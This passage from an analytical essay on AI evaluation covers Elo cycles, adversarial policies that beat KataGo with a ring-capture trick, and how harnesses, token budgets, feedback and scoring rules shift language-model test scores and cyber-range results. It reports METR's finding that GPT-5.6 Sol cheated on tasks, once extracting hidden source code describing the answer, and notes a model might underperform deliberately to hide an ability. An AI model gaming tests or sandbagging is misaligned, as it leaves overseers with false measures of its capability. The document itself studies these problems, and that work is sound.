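|---|---|---|---|
| Value version against policy version | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy version against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Value version against Zen | 40% | 58% | 46% |

Elo ratings predict the wrong winner in two of the three pairings. We can show this by applying the split to these three programs alone, counting the policy version's 100% score against Zen as 98% because a perfect score has no finite rating difference. The value version then leads the policy version by 147 points, the policy version leads Zen by 676, and Zen leads the value version by 70. Without a cycle, these leads would add up to zero. They add up to 893, so the cyclic part is a third of that, or about 298 points in each pairing. The ratings are 176 for the policy version, 26 for the value version and −202 for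 Zen. The policy version is therefore rated 150 points above the value version, but it loses to it because the cyclic part favors the value version by 298 points.

The extended system in the last column gives each program two more numbers, x and y, and adds x(i)y(j) − y(i)x(j) to the rating difference between programs i and j. This term can be positive for every pairing in a loop where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues report a much better fit to the eight programs' results, but some of the improvement is automatic because the system fits two extra numbers per program to only 28 pairings.

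They also point out that anyone can inflate a player's Elo by adding copies of an opponent it beats. If a second copy of B joins the three players above, A's rating rises to 72 points above B's and 144 above C's. The formula then predicts that A will score 70% against C, but its real score is still 10%. This is a practical concern for developers who test a program mainly against its own earlier versions, because their pool is full of near-copies.

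*On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real-world games are, as its subtitle puts it, "transitive, not additive", which would explain Elo's errors without cycles. If A scores 76% against B and B scores 76% against C, Elo predicts that A will score 91% against C, but the real figure might be 80%. The ratings would then put the players in the right order but still give bad forecasts. This is closer than a cycle to what happened with the odds bots in Jerusalem.

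### The same program against people and bots

The largest of DeepMind's searchless chess programs had a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against people and 2299 against bots. If both ratings were on the same scale, a player rated 2895 would score about 97% against one rated 2299. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible explanations.

One possible explanation is that people resign lost positions while bots play on, and the program sometimes fails to finish a won game. Its training treated all sufficiently winning moves as equally good, so it could switch between ways of winning without completing any. However, the researchers had added a fix. When the program gave each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, it consulted Stockfish, and if Stockfish agreed that the moves were winning, the program played Stockfish's choice. We expect this fix to have removed most of the effect.

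The ratings may also not be comparable. Most people on Lichess rarely play bots, so few games connect the two groups, and 2299 among bots may correspond to a higher number among people. Ruoss and colleagues also suggest that the program makes occasional tactical mistakes, which bots exploit more reliably than people do. A chess master who reviewed some of its games noticed such mistakes.

Only the last explanation concerns how well the program plays against different opponents. The others concern how games end and how the site calculates ratings. Having several other engines play in both groups would help to separate these explanations, because a mismatch between the rating scales should shift all the engines' ratings by a similar amount. Ruoss and colleagues tested only this program against people, so we don't know how much of the 596-point difference would remain after correcting for such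 a mismatch.

### Do cycles disappear at the top?

Cycles may matter only among weak players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that cycles shrink as skill increases. In their spinning top, height represents strength, and the width at each height represents the number of similarly strong strategies that beat one another in circles. Both ends are narrow because the weakest strategies lose to almost everything and the strongest beat almost everything. The researchers found roughly this shape in data from nine games.

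At middle levels of skill, a game can have an enormous number of strategies that beat one another in a cycle. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. The proof uses players who communicate through their moves. While a game is still undecided, each player can place stones in a pattern that carries 1,000 bits, enough to identify one strategy out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The two players can then win or lose according to any table of results drawn up in advance, including one that forms a cycle. Nobody plays like this on purpose, and these strategies are weak by any ordinary standard.

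If the picture is right, a program that beats every human professional should be near the top, where a player's rating is almost all we need to predict its results. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, was an obvious one to test.

### An attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't read its weights, and KataGo didn't learn from the games. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass.

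The training differed from self-play in a few ways:

1. The adversary started from a random network and played only against a frozen copy of KataGo.
2. It learned from its own moves and ignored KataGo's, since the aim was to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it searched ahead, it chose its own moves by the usual rule and took KataGo's replies from KataGo's own policy network.
4. It began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. Later, KataGo was also allowed to search more.

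Wang and colleagues tested exploitative play with a nearly perfect model of the opponent, KataGo. Their first adversary tricked KataGo into passing when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, which don't remove stones that people would agree are dead. It won 99.9% of its games when KataGo didn't search. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in the next test.

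So they repeated the training against the corrected version, and the new adversary found a real weakness. A player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it, and good players can usually tell long in advance whether a group is safe. The adversary lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until just before it loses the whole ring, often until one move before.

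| KataGo's search per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than any human at 4,096 search visits per move. More search helps, but it is hardly a practical defence, because ten million visits take over an hour per move on a good home computer. Training the adversary took 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

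The adversary plays terrible Go, even though scoring 97.3% against a superhuman program would normally put it more than 600 Elo points above that program. Tony Wang, the study's first author and a Go novice, beat it convincingly, and so did other novices when the researchers put it on a public server for a month. The project's page *Human games* notes one caveat, that the adversary was predicting Wang's moves as if he were KataGo. The researchers expect that it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because it also did badly against some older versions of KataGo.

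The novice, KataGo and the adversary therefore form a cycle like A, B and C. In the strict version of the spinning top, any strategy on a higher level beats every strategy on a lower one, so three players in a cycle must be on the same level. Either this version doesn't describe Go, or KataGo is much further from the top than its record against people suggests. We lean towards the second explanation, because human professionals use only a tiny and rather uniform sample of the possible ways to play Go.

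### A handicap that didn't help

The adversary had the arguably unrealistic advantage of unlimited practice against an opponent that never changed, but people can exploit the same weakness without that advantage. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on an online server. The bot's operator had no connection with the researchers.

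Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine stones. A human professional who received nine stones would beat practically any opponent, human or machine. As with Stockfish at queen odds, this is no measure of KataGo's general strength. The extra stones were worth very little to it because it would still build a large ring of stones and lose it. How much a handicap is worth therefore depends on how the other side plays as well as on how strong it is. (Wang and colleagues don't say how many games Pelrine played at nine stones, so this is only evidence that it can be done.)

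Other programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. ELF had won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals, so anyone who won 3.5% of games against it through ordinary play would have to be very good. Other people later used the attack by hand against both programs, as well as against FineArt and SAI. SAI had practiced on lopsided boards, but this apparently didn't protect it.

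Exploitability measures this kind of weakness. It is the highest score any opponent could get against a program, minus 50%, in a game made fair by alternating colours. Nobody can calculate it for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Each successful attack gives a lower bound, which for KataGo at 4,096 visits is 47 percentage points out of a possible 50. An unsuccessful attack gives no upper bound.

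### Attempts to defend Go programs

KataGo's developer responded quickly, and from December 2022 started 0.08% of its training games from positions based on the attack. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against a new KataGo network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of 400 games against the new network at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

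Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence further and tried two others. One was nine rounds of training in which KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other was a new program built on a vision transformer instead of KataGo's convolutional network.

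| Defence | New attack | Defender's search | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special positions, network of December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 visits | 91% |
| Special positions, network of December 2023 | ring attack | 4,096 visits | 65% |
| More special positions, network of May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 visits | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 visits | 42% |
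| Nine rounds of training | separately trained adversary | 512 visits | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | same adversary | 4,096 visits | 4% |
| Vision transformer | adapted ring attack | 65,536 visits | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one here that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, as if it could then take one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, so a group of the adversary's stones that had looked dead survives. The mistake is strange because KataGo's network receives information about which moves this rule forbids. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, Pelrine learned to use this attack as well.

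The defences worked well against any fixed attack. After each of the nine rounds, KataGo soon won more than 95% of its games against the adversary it had just trained against. But all nine adversaries used rings, which differed mainly in their size, their position and the stones inside them. Tseng and colleagues say that people hardly notice these differences and find all the versions about equally easy to stop. KataGo, however, had to learn each one almost separately. It seems to have learned about particular shapes, whereas a novice learns from one sentence of advice that a ring can be surrounded.

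Nine rounds of training did not make KataGo safe at higher search, as the ninth adversary's 42% shows, despite the 4% in the table. Good results against one adversary had also been misleading during the training. The versions of KataGo from rounds five, six and eight held up well against the adversaries trained to beat them, but the ninth adversary then beat all three, so those earlier adversaries had probably just got stuck in training.

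Still, the defences made attacks harder. The separately trained adversary reached an 81% win rate with less than 5% of the computing power spent on the defended KataGo, but it couldn't extend that success to games where KataGo searched more deeply, which the original adversary had done easily. Over the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work, if someone finds a way to produce them with less computing power. We know of no published attack of this kind on a KataGo network newer than May 2024.

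### Is self-play the cause?

KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn to judge whether a group is safe by looking at small areas of the board, and that this fails for very large groups. The vision transformer was a test of that idea, and it also lost to the ring attack. It lost 2.5% of its games at 512 visits even to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that self-play is a likely cause. A program that trains only against itself may never encounter a dangerous ring, so its training doesn't correct its misjudgment of them.

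This argument works by elimination, and it has not ruled out other possible causes. All the programs that have lost to the attack learned in a similar way, but they also all use deep networks and tree search. A direct test would need an equally strong Go program trained against a wider range of opponents, which would be very expensive to build.

Smaller experiments suggest that training against varied opponents helps somewhat. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports one in which researchers froze trained players of a two-player game and trained a new opponent against each. Players that had trained against a population of opponents were generally harder to exploit than one that had first learned to play alone, but each player's new opponent eventually beat it more than half the time.

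How well self-play works also seems to depend on the game. *GARIP* (2026) tests a training method that keeps a program close to a running average of its own past play, so that it doesn't cycle between strategies as it adapts to its latest opponent. The researchers trained small programs on four board games and again measured how often a freshly trained opponent could beat them. The method made programs harder to exploit in Connect Four and Othello. In Animal Shogi, a simplified form of Japanese chess on a 3×4 board, plain self-play gave the best result, with the new opponent winning only 25% of games. The researchers found no sign of cycling in that game, so the method had no cycling to correct. These programs are far weaker than KataGo, and the pattern may not hold at its level.

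### Odds bots against engines

Unlike KataGo, Leela's odds networks trained against programs that imitate people, so they might do well against people and badly against engines. One contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* guessed that the bots' tricks would probably not work so well on other engines. Kaufman disagreed. He thought the odds bots' advantage over normal engines was probably smaller when giving odds to a traditional engine, but that it was "still clearly true" that they had one.

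He gave no scores, and his "probably" suggests the developers had tested this less than play against imitators. His point about avoiding even exchanges makes the claim plausible, but we can't tell whether the advantage against a traditional engine is 50 Elo points or 300.

Kaufman also reported little difference between giving odds to a person rated 2500 and giving them to an imitator that is equally strong in ordinary chess. If that holds generally, developers can test against imitators instead of people. We are cautious because of two earlier results. Search-contempt gained far more against Joshi's fixed test opponent than in online games, so results against at least one program were a poor predictor of results against people. And an imitator copies what people usually do, so even a million test games against imitators might never have revealed the king-shuffling that earned Restrepo his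 draws.

### OpenAI Five's public games

A developer can also let many strangers look for weaknesses. OpenAI did this with OpenAI Five, a program that controlled all five players on a team in the video game Dota 2. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes four days in April 2019 when anyone could play against it. OpenAI wanted to find out whether creative or unusual play could beat it consistently. The program faced 3,193 teams in 7,257 games and won 99.4% of them, counting a game as a win if the human team abandoned it. Twenty-nine teams won a total of 42 games.

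At least 13 of those 42 wins were therefore by teams that had already won once. Luck can't explain this. People won about one game in 173 overall, so if every game had been equally hard, the 29 teams would have needed about 2,250 more games to win 13 of them, or nearly 80 games per team in four days. Either these teams were much better than the rest or they had found something that worked repeatedly. The totals don't show which, though Czarnecki and colleagues mention exploits that human players found in OpenAI Five.

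If the winners were simply very strong, 99.4% is a reasonable estimate of how often the program would beat another few thousand ordinary teams. But if they had found a trick, its win rate would start to fall as soon as they told other people, much as KataGo's did once people learned about the rings.

A good public record is also weaker evidence of safety than you might expect from the number of games. Go players, including many professionals, had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the ring weakness before their adversary found it about three years later. Most of those players wanted to improve their own game or analyse a position, and hardly any were trying to make the program fail. OpenAI's visitors had more reason to try odd strategies, but they had only four days, and each team played just over two games on average.

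## What do tests under restricted conditions show about current AI models?

Tests of language models rarely involve an opponent. The tester gives the model a set of tasks and decides how much computation it may use, which tools it gets and what counts as success. Any of these choices can handicap the model. In the chess tests by Pleiss and colleagues, for example, GPT-5 chose illegal moves far more often at its lowest reasoning setting.

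Limits on the model, such as a small budget, few tools or a poor harness, tend to make its score too low. The score tends to be too high when testers simplify the task by leaving out the people who would defend a real network, setting a clearer goal than real work has, or telling the model when an answer is wrong. The scoring rule can make the score too low or too high.

| Testers' choice | Usual error | What they measured | Under one condition | Under another |
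|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | too low | GPT-6 Astra's score on unfamiliar games | 62.7% with a minimal harness | 99.9% with its developer's memory features |
| Budget | too low | open maths problems GPT-6 Astra solved | 2 of 68 at $300 each | 5 of 68 with more money and attempts |
| Hints | too high | gain from answering exam questions repeatedly | 9.3 points without feedback | 25.2 points when told if an answer is right |
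| Scoring | either | length of task GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time | 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure | over 270 hours if it counts as success |

The table has no row for the absence of defenders, though this may matter more than any condition in it. We know of no test that ran the same attack on a computer network with and without defenders.

### One model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must work out what the controls do and what the goal is. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the new model in September 2026. With the Standard harness, which is the same for all developers, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations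 so that the model can continue.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | about $50,000 | about $23,000 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | about $38,000 | about $21,000 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | about $48,000 | about $19,000 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | about $41,000 | about $19,000 |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | about $37,000 | about $18,000 |
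| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | about $26,000 | about $17,000 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different levels of reasoning effort. The gap between the harnesses is 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort. Changing the effort level changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter, so the effect of one limit depends heavily on the others.

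The Standard runs cost more at every effort level, so lower spending doesn't explain their lower scores. In games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes. We guess that with the Standard harness, Astra repeatedly had to work out things it had already understood a few moves earlier.

ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers and the adapter to find out what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports mixed up the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored on the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had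 already described the effect in July, when the company kept Sol's reasoning between requests and condensed its conversations. If the 7.8% had also tripled, Sol would have scored about 23%. Astra is far ahead in any of these comparisons, but its lead in the popular one comes partly from the harness.

Lifting too many limits can also change what a test measures. In a third harness, Astra could run its own code, and it wrote a small library of programs for each game. For one maze, it wrote a route finder, then added rules for combat and moving guards. ARC Prize treats those results as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

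### What a budget hides

The research organisation Epoch AI tests models on 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who keeps a catalogue of such problems, chose ones he considered significant and difficult (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check. It gets one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours.

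Of the first five models tested, only GPT-6 Astra solved any problems. It solved two, for $218 and $247. All the other attempts ran out of budget, so the 3% score measures what Astra can do for $300 and doesn't show where it would get stuck with a larger budget.

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. Astra solved three more problems, and each solution cost more than $300.

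| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of a solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The $300 limit therefore separated the two problems that Astra solves every time from three that it solves occasionally. Solving all five took attempts costing over $220,000 in total, compared with about $20,000 for the official run, which solved two. Epoch AI doesn't count the extra three towards Astra's score, because the conditions varied from attempt to attempt.

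Astra made 172 attempts at the other 63 problems, usually two to five per problem, and solved none. If it had a one-in-three chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it would still fail three times in a row 30% of the time. Astra may therefore be able to solve some of the 63 at the same cost.

Writing the proof in Lean is a further handicap. After an OpenAI model settled another of Erdős's problems in an 18-page proof, the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mostly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could find a proof and run out of money before translating it. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of over 700 proofs by OpenAI. Those proofs don't change Astra's score of 3%, but they show that, within two months, the score was far too low as an estimate of the share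 of these problems that AI could solve.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made the most systematic measurements of how token budgets affect performance. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain in points |
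|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software changes) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

A small budget isn't always a handicap. On HealthBench, the models gained almost nothing from 600 times as many tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because the test used only 12 problems and the average gain was fewer than 1.5 problems. The gains also depend on the starting point. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports a rise of about 25% on the two programming benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, but models have already made most of that gain by the time they reach the largest of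 the usual budgets.

To see whether a test stopped too early, McFadyen and colleagues calculated how steeply the score y was still rising at the largest budget B:

g = (y(B) − y(B/2)) / log₁₀ 2.

g is the gain in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A model that scores 60% with 5 million tokens and 61% with 10 million has a g of 3.3. All six models were still gaining more than one point per tenfold increase on TerminalBench when the test ended.

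### A deliberately low limit

Testers sometimes deliberately give models a small token budget. AISI estimates models' time horizons on hacking tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of a human expert's time, that it completes 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) explained that AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that cap, the newest models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon. Masters who gave odds had a similar problem, because they could learn little from a level game about how weak an amateur was.

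Giving every model the same token cap can understate both how capable models are and how fast they are improving. AISI later estimated that the best models' horizon rises from roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens to 14 hours at 50 million, though the second figure is an extrapolation because the longest task in the set takes 12 hours. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens.

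AISI explains part of this by the work that long tasks require. The number of tokens C that a model needs for a task grows with the human time h approximately as

C ∝ h^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0.

If tokens were the only limit, a token budget 20 times as large would extend the horizon by a factor of 20^(1/b), or between 20 and about 70. The horizon rose only sevenfold, so the larger budget evidently removed one limit and left others, such as the model's reliability over a long task.

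### Hints and scoring rules

McFadyen and colleagues also let the models answer each question up to 999 times. In one condition, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer, and in the other, it reported whether the answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the reported gains imply that about 24% of first answers were correct in each condition. With repeated answers, accuracy rose to about 33% without feedback on correctness and 50% with it.

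A test is easier if the model can keep guessing until it is told that its answer is correct. That feedback may be realistic for some work, since a hacker knows when a password has worked and a programmer can run the tests. On SWE-Bench Pro, where the model could already run code, the feedback added only about 3 points to the gain from repeated answers.

The scoring was generous even without feedback, because a question counted as solved if any of the model's answers was correct. When the researchers counted only the first or the last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. Extra budget could therefore give a worse result there to someone who sees only the final answer, much as extra search led to worse results in Leela's odds games.

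Scoring mattered far more in an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR, a non-profit that estimates the time horizons of AI models on software tasks. METR (2026) found that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated Sol's time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, in three ways.

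| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| count as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| count as success | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly three times, fails three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the tester discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. METR's differences are much larger because a few results on the longest tasks largely determine the time horizon.

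Counting cheating as failure probably gives too low an estimate, since Sol might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had found no shortcut. The estimate could also be too high, because any cheating that METR missed counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts assumes the rest are typical, which is doubtful if a model cheats mostly when it is stuck. It also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The highest figure reflects how good Sol is at getting around the test, which is a real ability but different from being able to do 270 hours of software work.

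METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. It also thinks the prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. It relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend for its overall judgement that Sol wasn't significantly beyond the best existing models.

### An attack without defenders

AISI's hacking tasks mostly test single skills, so AISI also built simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, to test whole attacks. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from the first look around the network to full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this model, made by Anthropic, was the first to complete the attack.

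| Model | Reported | Complete attacks | 95% interval for its success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

We calculated the intervals assuming that attempts are independent. Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version of Mythos is better, although it also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, that the first version couldn't. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The first version got stuck in the ordinary office part of that network, so we can infer little from its failure about its ability to attack industrial systems.

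The models had up to 100 million tokens per attempt at The Last Ones. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million, so every model would have scored zero with the 2.5 million that AISI allowed for its single-skill tasks.

The range was easier to attack than many real networks, however. It had no active defenders or defensive software, and the test didn't penalize models for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

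By a rough calculation, the missing alarms could change the success rate substantially. Suppose each of the 32 steps has a 2% chance of alerting a defender who then stops the attack. The attacker would get through unnoticed 52% of the time, and a success rate of 30% would fall to 16%. With a 5% chance per step, it would fall to 6%. The 2% and 5% figures are invented, and a model that expected defenders might work more stealthily, which would take more time and tokens.

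AISI next used a better-protected range called Zero Energy, in which it had planted no route for the attacker to find. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* says AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had done so. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11, not counting one run that an infrastructure fault cut short. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

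This result overstates the models' abilities in some ways and understates them in others. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several conditions that made the attack easier. The range's computers had automatic protection, but there was no security team or other incident response. AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects login secrets because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. But AISI thought that a better harness, a bigger budget or help from a person could have improved the results.

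The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling". That seems right for this network and starting position, but it doesn't follow for an attack from outside or against a security team. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre made the second point too, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, but he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The test may therefore have been harder than a real attack on a company with worse protection and nobody monitoring its network.

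### Further training as a way to draw out ability

Testers who can alter a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) can also elicit ability by fine-tuning it, which means training it a little further on examples of the task. They then test it on new examples. Unlike fine-tuning, changes to prompts, tools and budgets leave the model itself unchanged.

A little training can help a lot if the model already has most of the necessary skill but seldom uses it, perhaps because it misinterprets the task or tends to answer in another form. If a few hundred examples produce a large gain, the original score probably understated what the model could do, whereas a gain that takes millions of examples mostly comes from teaching the model something new. There is no sharp line between these cases, so it is more useful to plot the score against the number of training examples, using separate tasks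 for training and testing.

Leela's odds networks are the clearest example. With fairly little further training, they beat grandmasters who had usually won at knight odds before. Anyone judging Leela's potential by those earlier matches would have greatly underestimated it.

We can't say how large the effect of further training on the tasks would be for the language models, because ARC Prize, Epoch AI and McFadyen and colleagues describe changes to harnesses, budgets and feedback, but no such training. McFadyen and colleagues used simple methods that would work on every benchmark because they wanted a lower bound. A useful experiment would fine-tune an older and a newer model on the same few hundred tasks and test both on new ones, with the original models as controls. If the older model caught up, much of the gap between their published scores would have come from elicitation.

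Such experiments are especially relevant to open models, whose weights anyone can download, because users can do the fine-tuning themselves. Testing an open model without fine-tuning could therefore miss what a determined user could do with it. Haigh expects open models with hacking abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, based on AISI's estimate that open models are four to six months behind the best ones.

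A model could also underperform deliberately if it recognised a test and had some reason to hide an ability.

### Is a low score at least a safe lower bound?

People often treat a score under restrictions as a safe minimum, on the grounds that the model can only do better without them. Write A(e, T) for a model's success rate at task T with set-up e, which covers its budget, tools, harness and any further training. Its ability at T is the best it could achieve with any set-up:

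C(T) = max over e of A(e, T) ≥ A(e₀, T),

where e₀ is the set-up in the test. The inequality is true by definition, because the test's own set-up is one of the options. If Mythos completed The Last Ones under AISI's conditions, it has the ability to do so.

This only helps with the same task, so a 30% success rate without defenders is not a minimum for the success rate against them. Testers also have to estimate A from a limited number of attempts. If 3 of 10 attempts succeed, a cautious minimum is 7%. The estimate can also be too high if the scoring credits undetected cheating or accepts any one of many answers.

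A user's set-up may also be more restricted than the tester's. AISI tested the Astra models without the safeguards that public versions have, so its results overstate what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A change that looks like an improvement can also lower a score. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse on ARC-AGI-3 with low reasoning effort than with none.

Comparing models is riskier still. If tests show only that one model can score at least 60% and another at least 10%, the second might still be better. Equal budgets make the comparison fairer, but they can also hide a newer model's advantage, as the 2.5 million token cap did.

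The biggest problem is that safety decisions often need an upper bound on what a model can do. A developer who wants to release a model has to argue that it can't do some dangerous thing, and a low score under restrictions isn't enough to show that. Stockfish's one win in ten at queen odds was a good lower bound on what a chess program could do against titotal, but it didn't indicate what the odds networks would later achieve. To argue that a model can't do a task, testers have to try hard to make it succeed and show that more effort has stopped helping.

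A flat curve of score against budget is some evidence of that, but the harness may be keeping it flat. McFadyen and colleagues warn that limits on time or turns can flatten the curve. Astra's runs with the Standard harness cost more than its runs with the adapter but scored far lower, so a tester who had varied only the budget might have concluded that Astra couldn't master the games.

For a reader to use a score as a minimum, the report has to state:

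- which version of the model the testers used, and whether its safeguards were on;
- the budget per attempt, and how fast the score was still rising at the end of it;
- the tools and harness, including what the model could remember between steps;
- the number of attempts, and whether one success in several was enough;
- any feedback during the task, and how the testers looked for cheating and scored it;
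- how the task differs from the real one, including defenders, starting position and clarity of the goal;
- what else the testers tried in order to raise the score, including further training.

Some organisations already publish much of this. For a separate set of unsolved problems, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) specifies the tools, a budget of one million output tokens and four runs per problem. It also notes that Epoch AI still hopes to try techniques from recent discoveries. McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing the whole curve of score against budget. Measuring the effect of a simplified task requires a separate experiment, and AISI plans one for Zero Energy. In the next version, models will start either outside or inside the network, which should show how much the accidental head start helped.

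## How does training on real settings change what a test shows?

A test usually contains a different mix of tasks from the work it is supposed to represent, so its score can be misleading even when the budget, tools and harness are realistic. Training can widen or narrow the gap between the score and performance on the real work, because it seldom improves a system equally on every kind of task.

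### The mix of tasks

Suppose a share w_k of all tasks belongs to kind k, and the system succeeds at a proportion p_k of them. Its overall success rate is

A = Σ over k of w_k · p_k.

The test and the real work have different shares w_k, so the same system gets a different A in each. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, describes most AI benchmarks as sets of well-defined, self-contained tasks with answers that are easy to check. Tasks at work often depend on other people, and a task's goal may change halfway through. We'll call the first kind of task tidy and the second messy.

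In this invented example, 80% of the test's tasks are tidy, compared with 30% of the tasks at work.

| System | Tidy tasks solved | Messy tasks solved | Test score | Success at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 78% | 48% |
| After training on real work | 90% | 60% | 84% | 69% |
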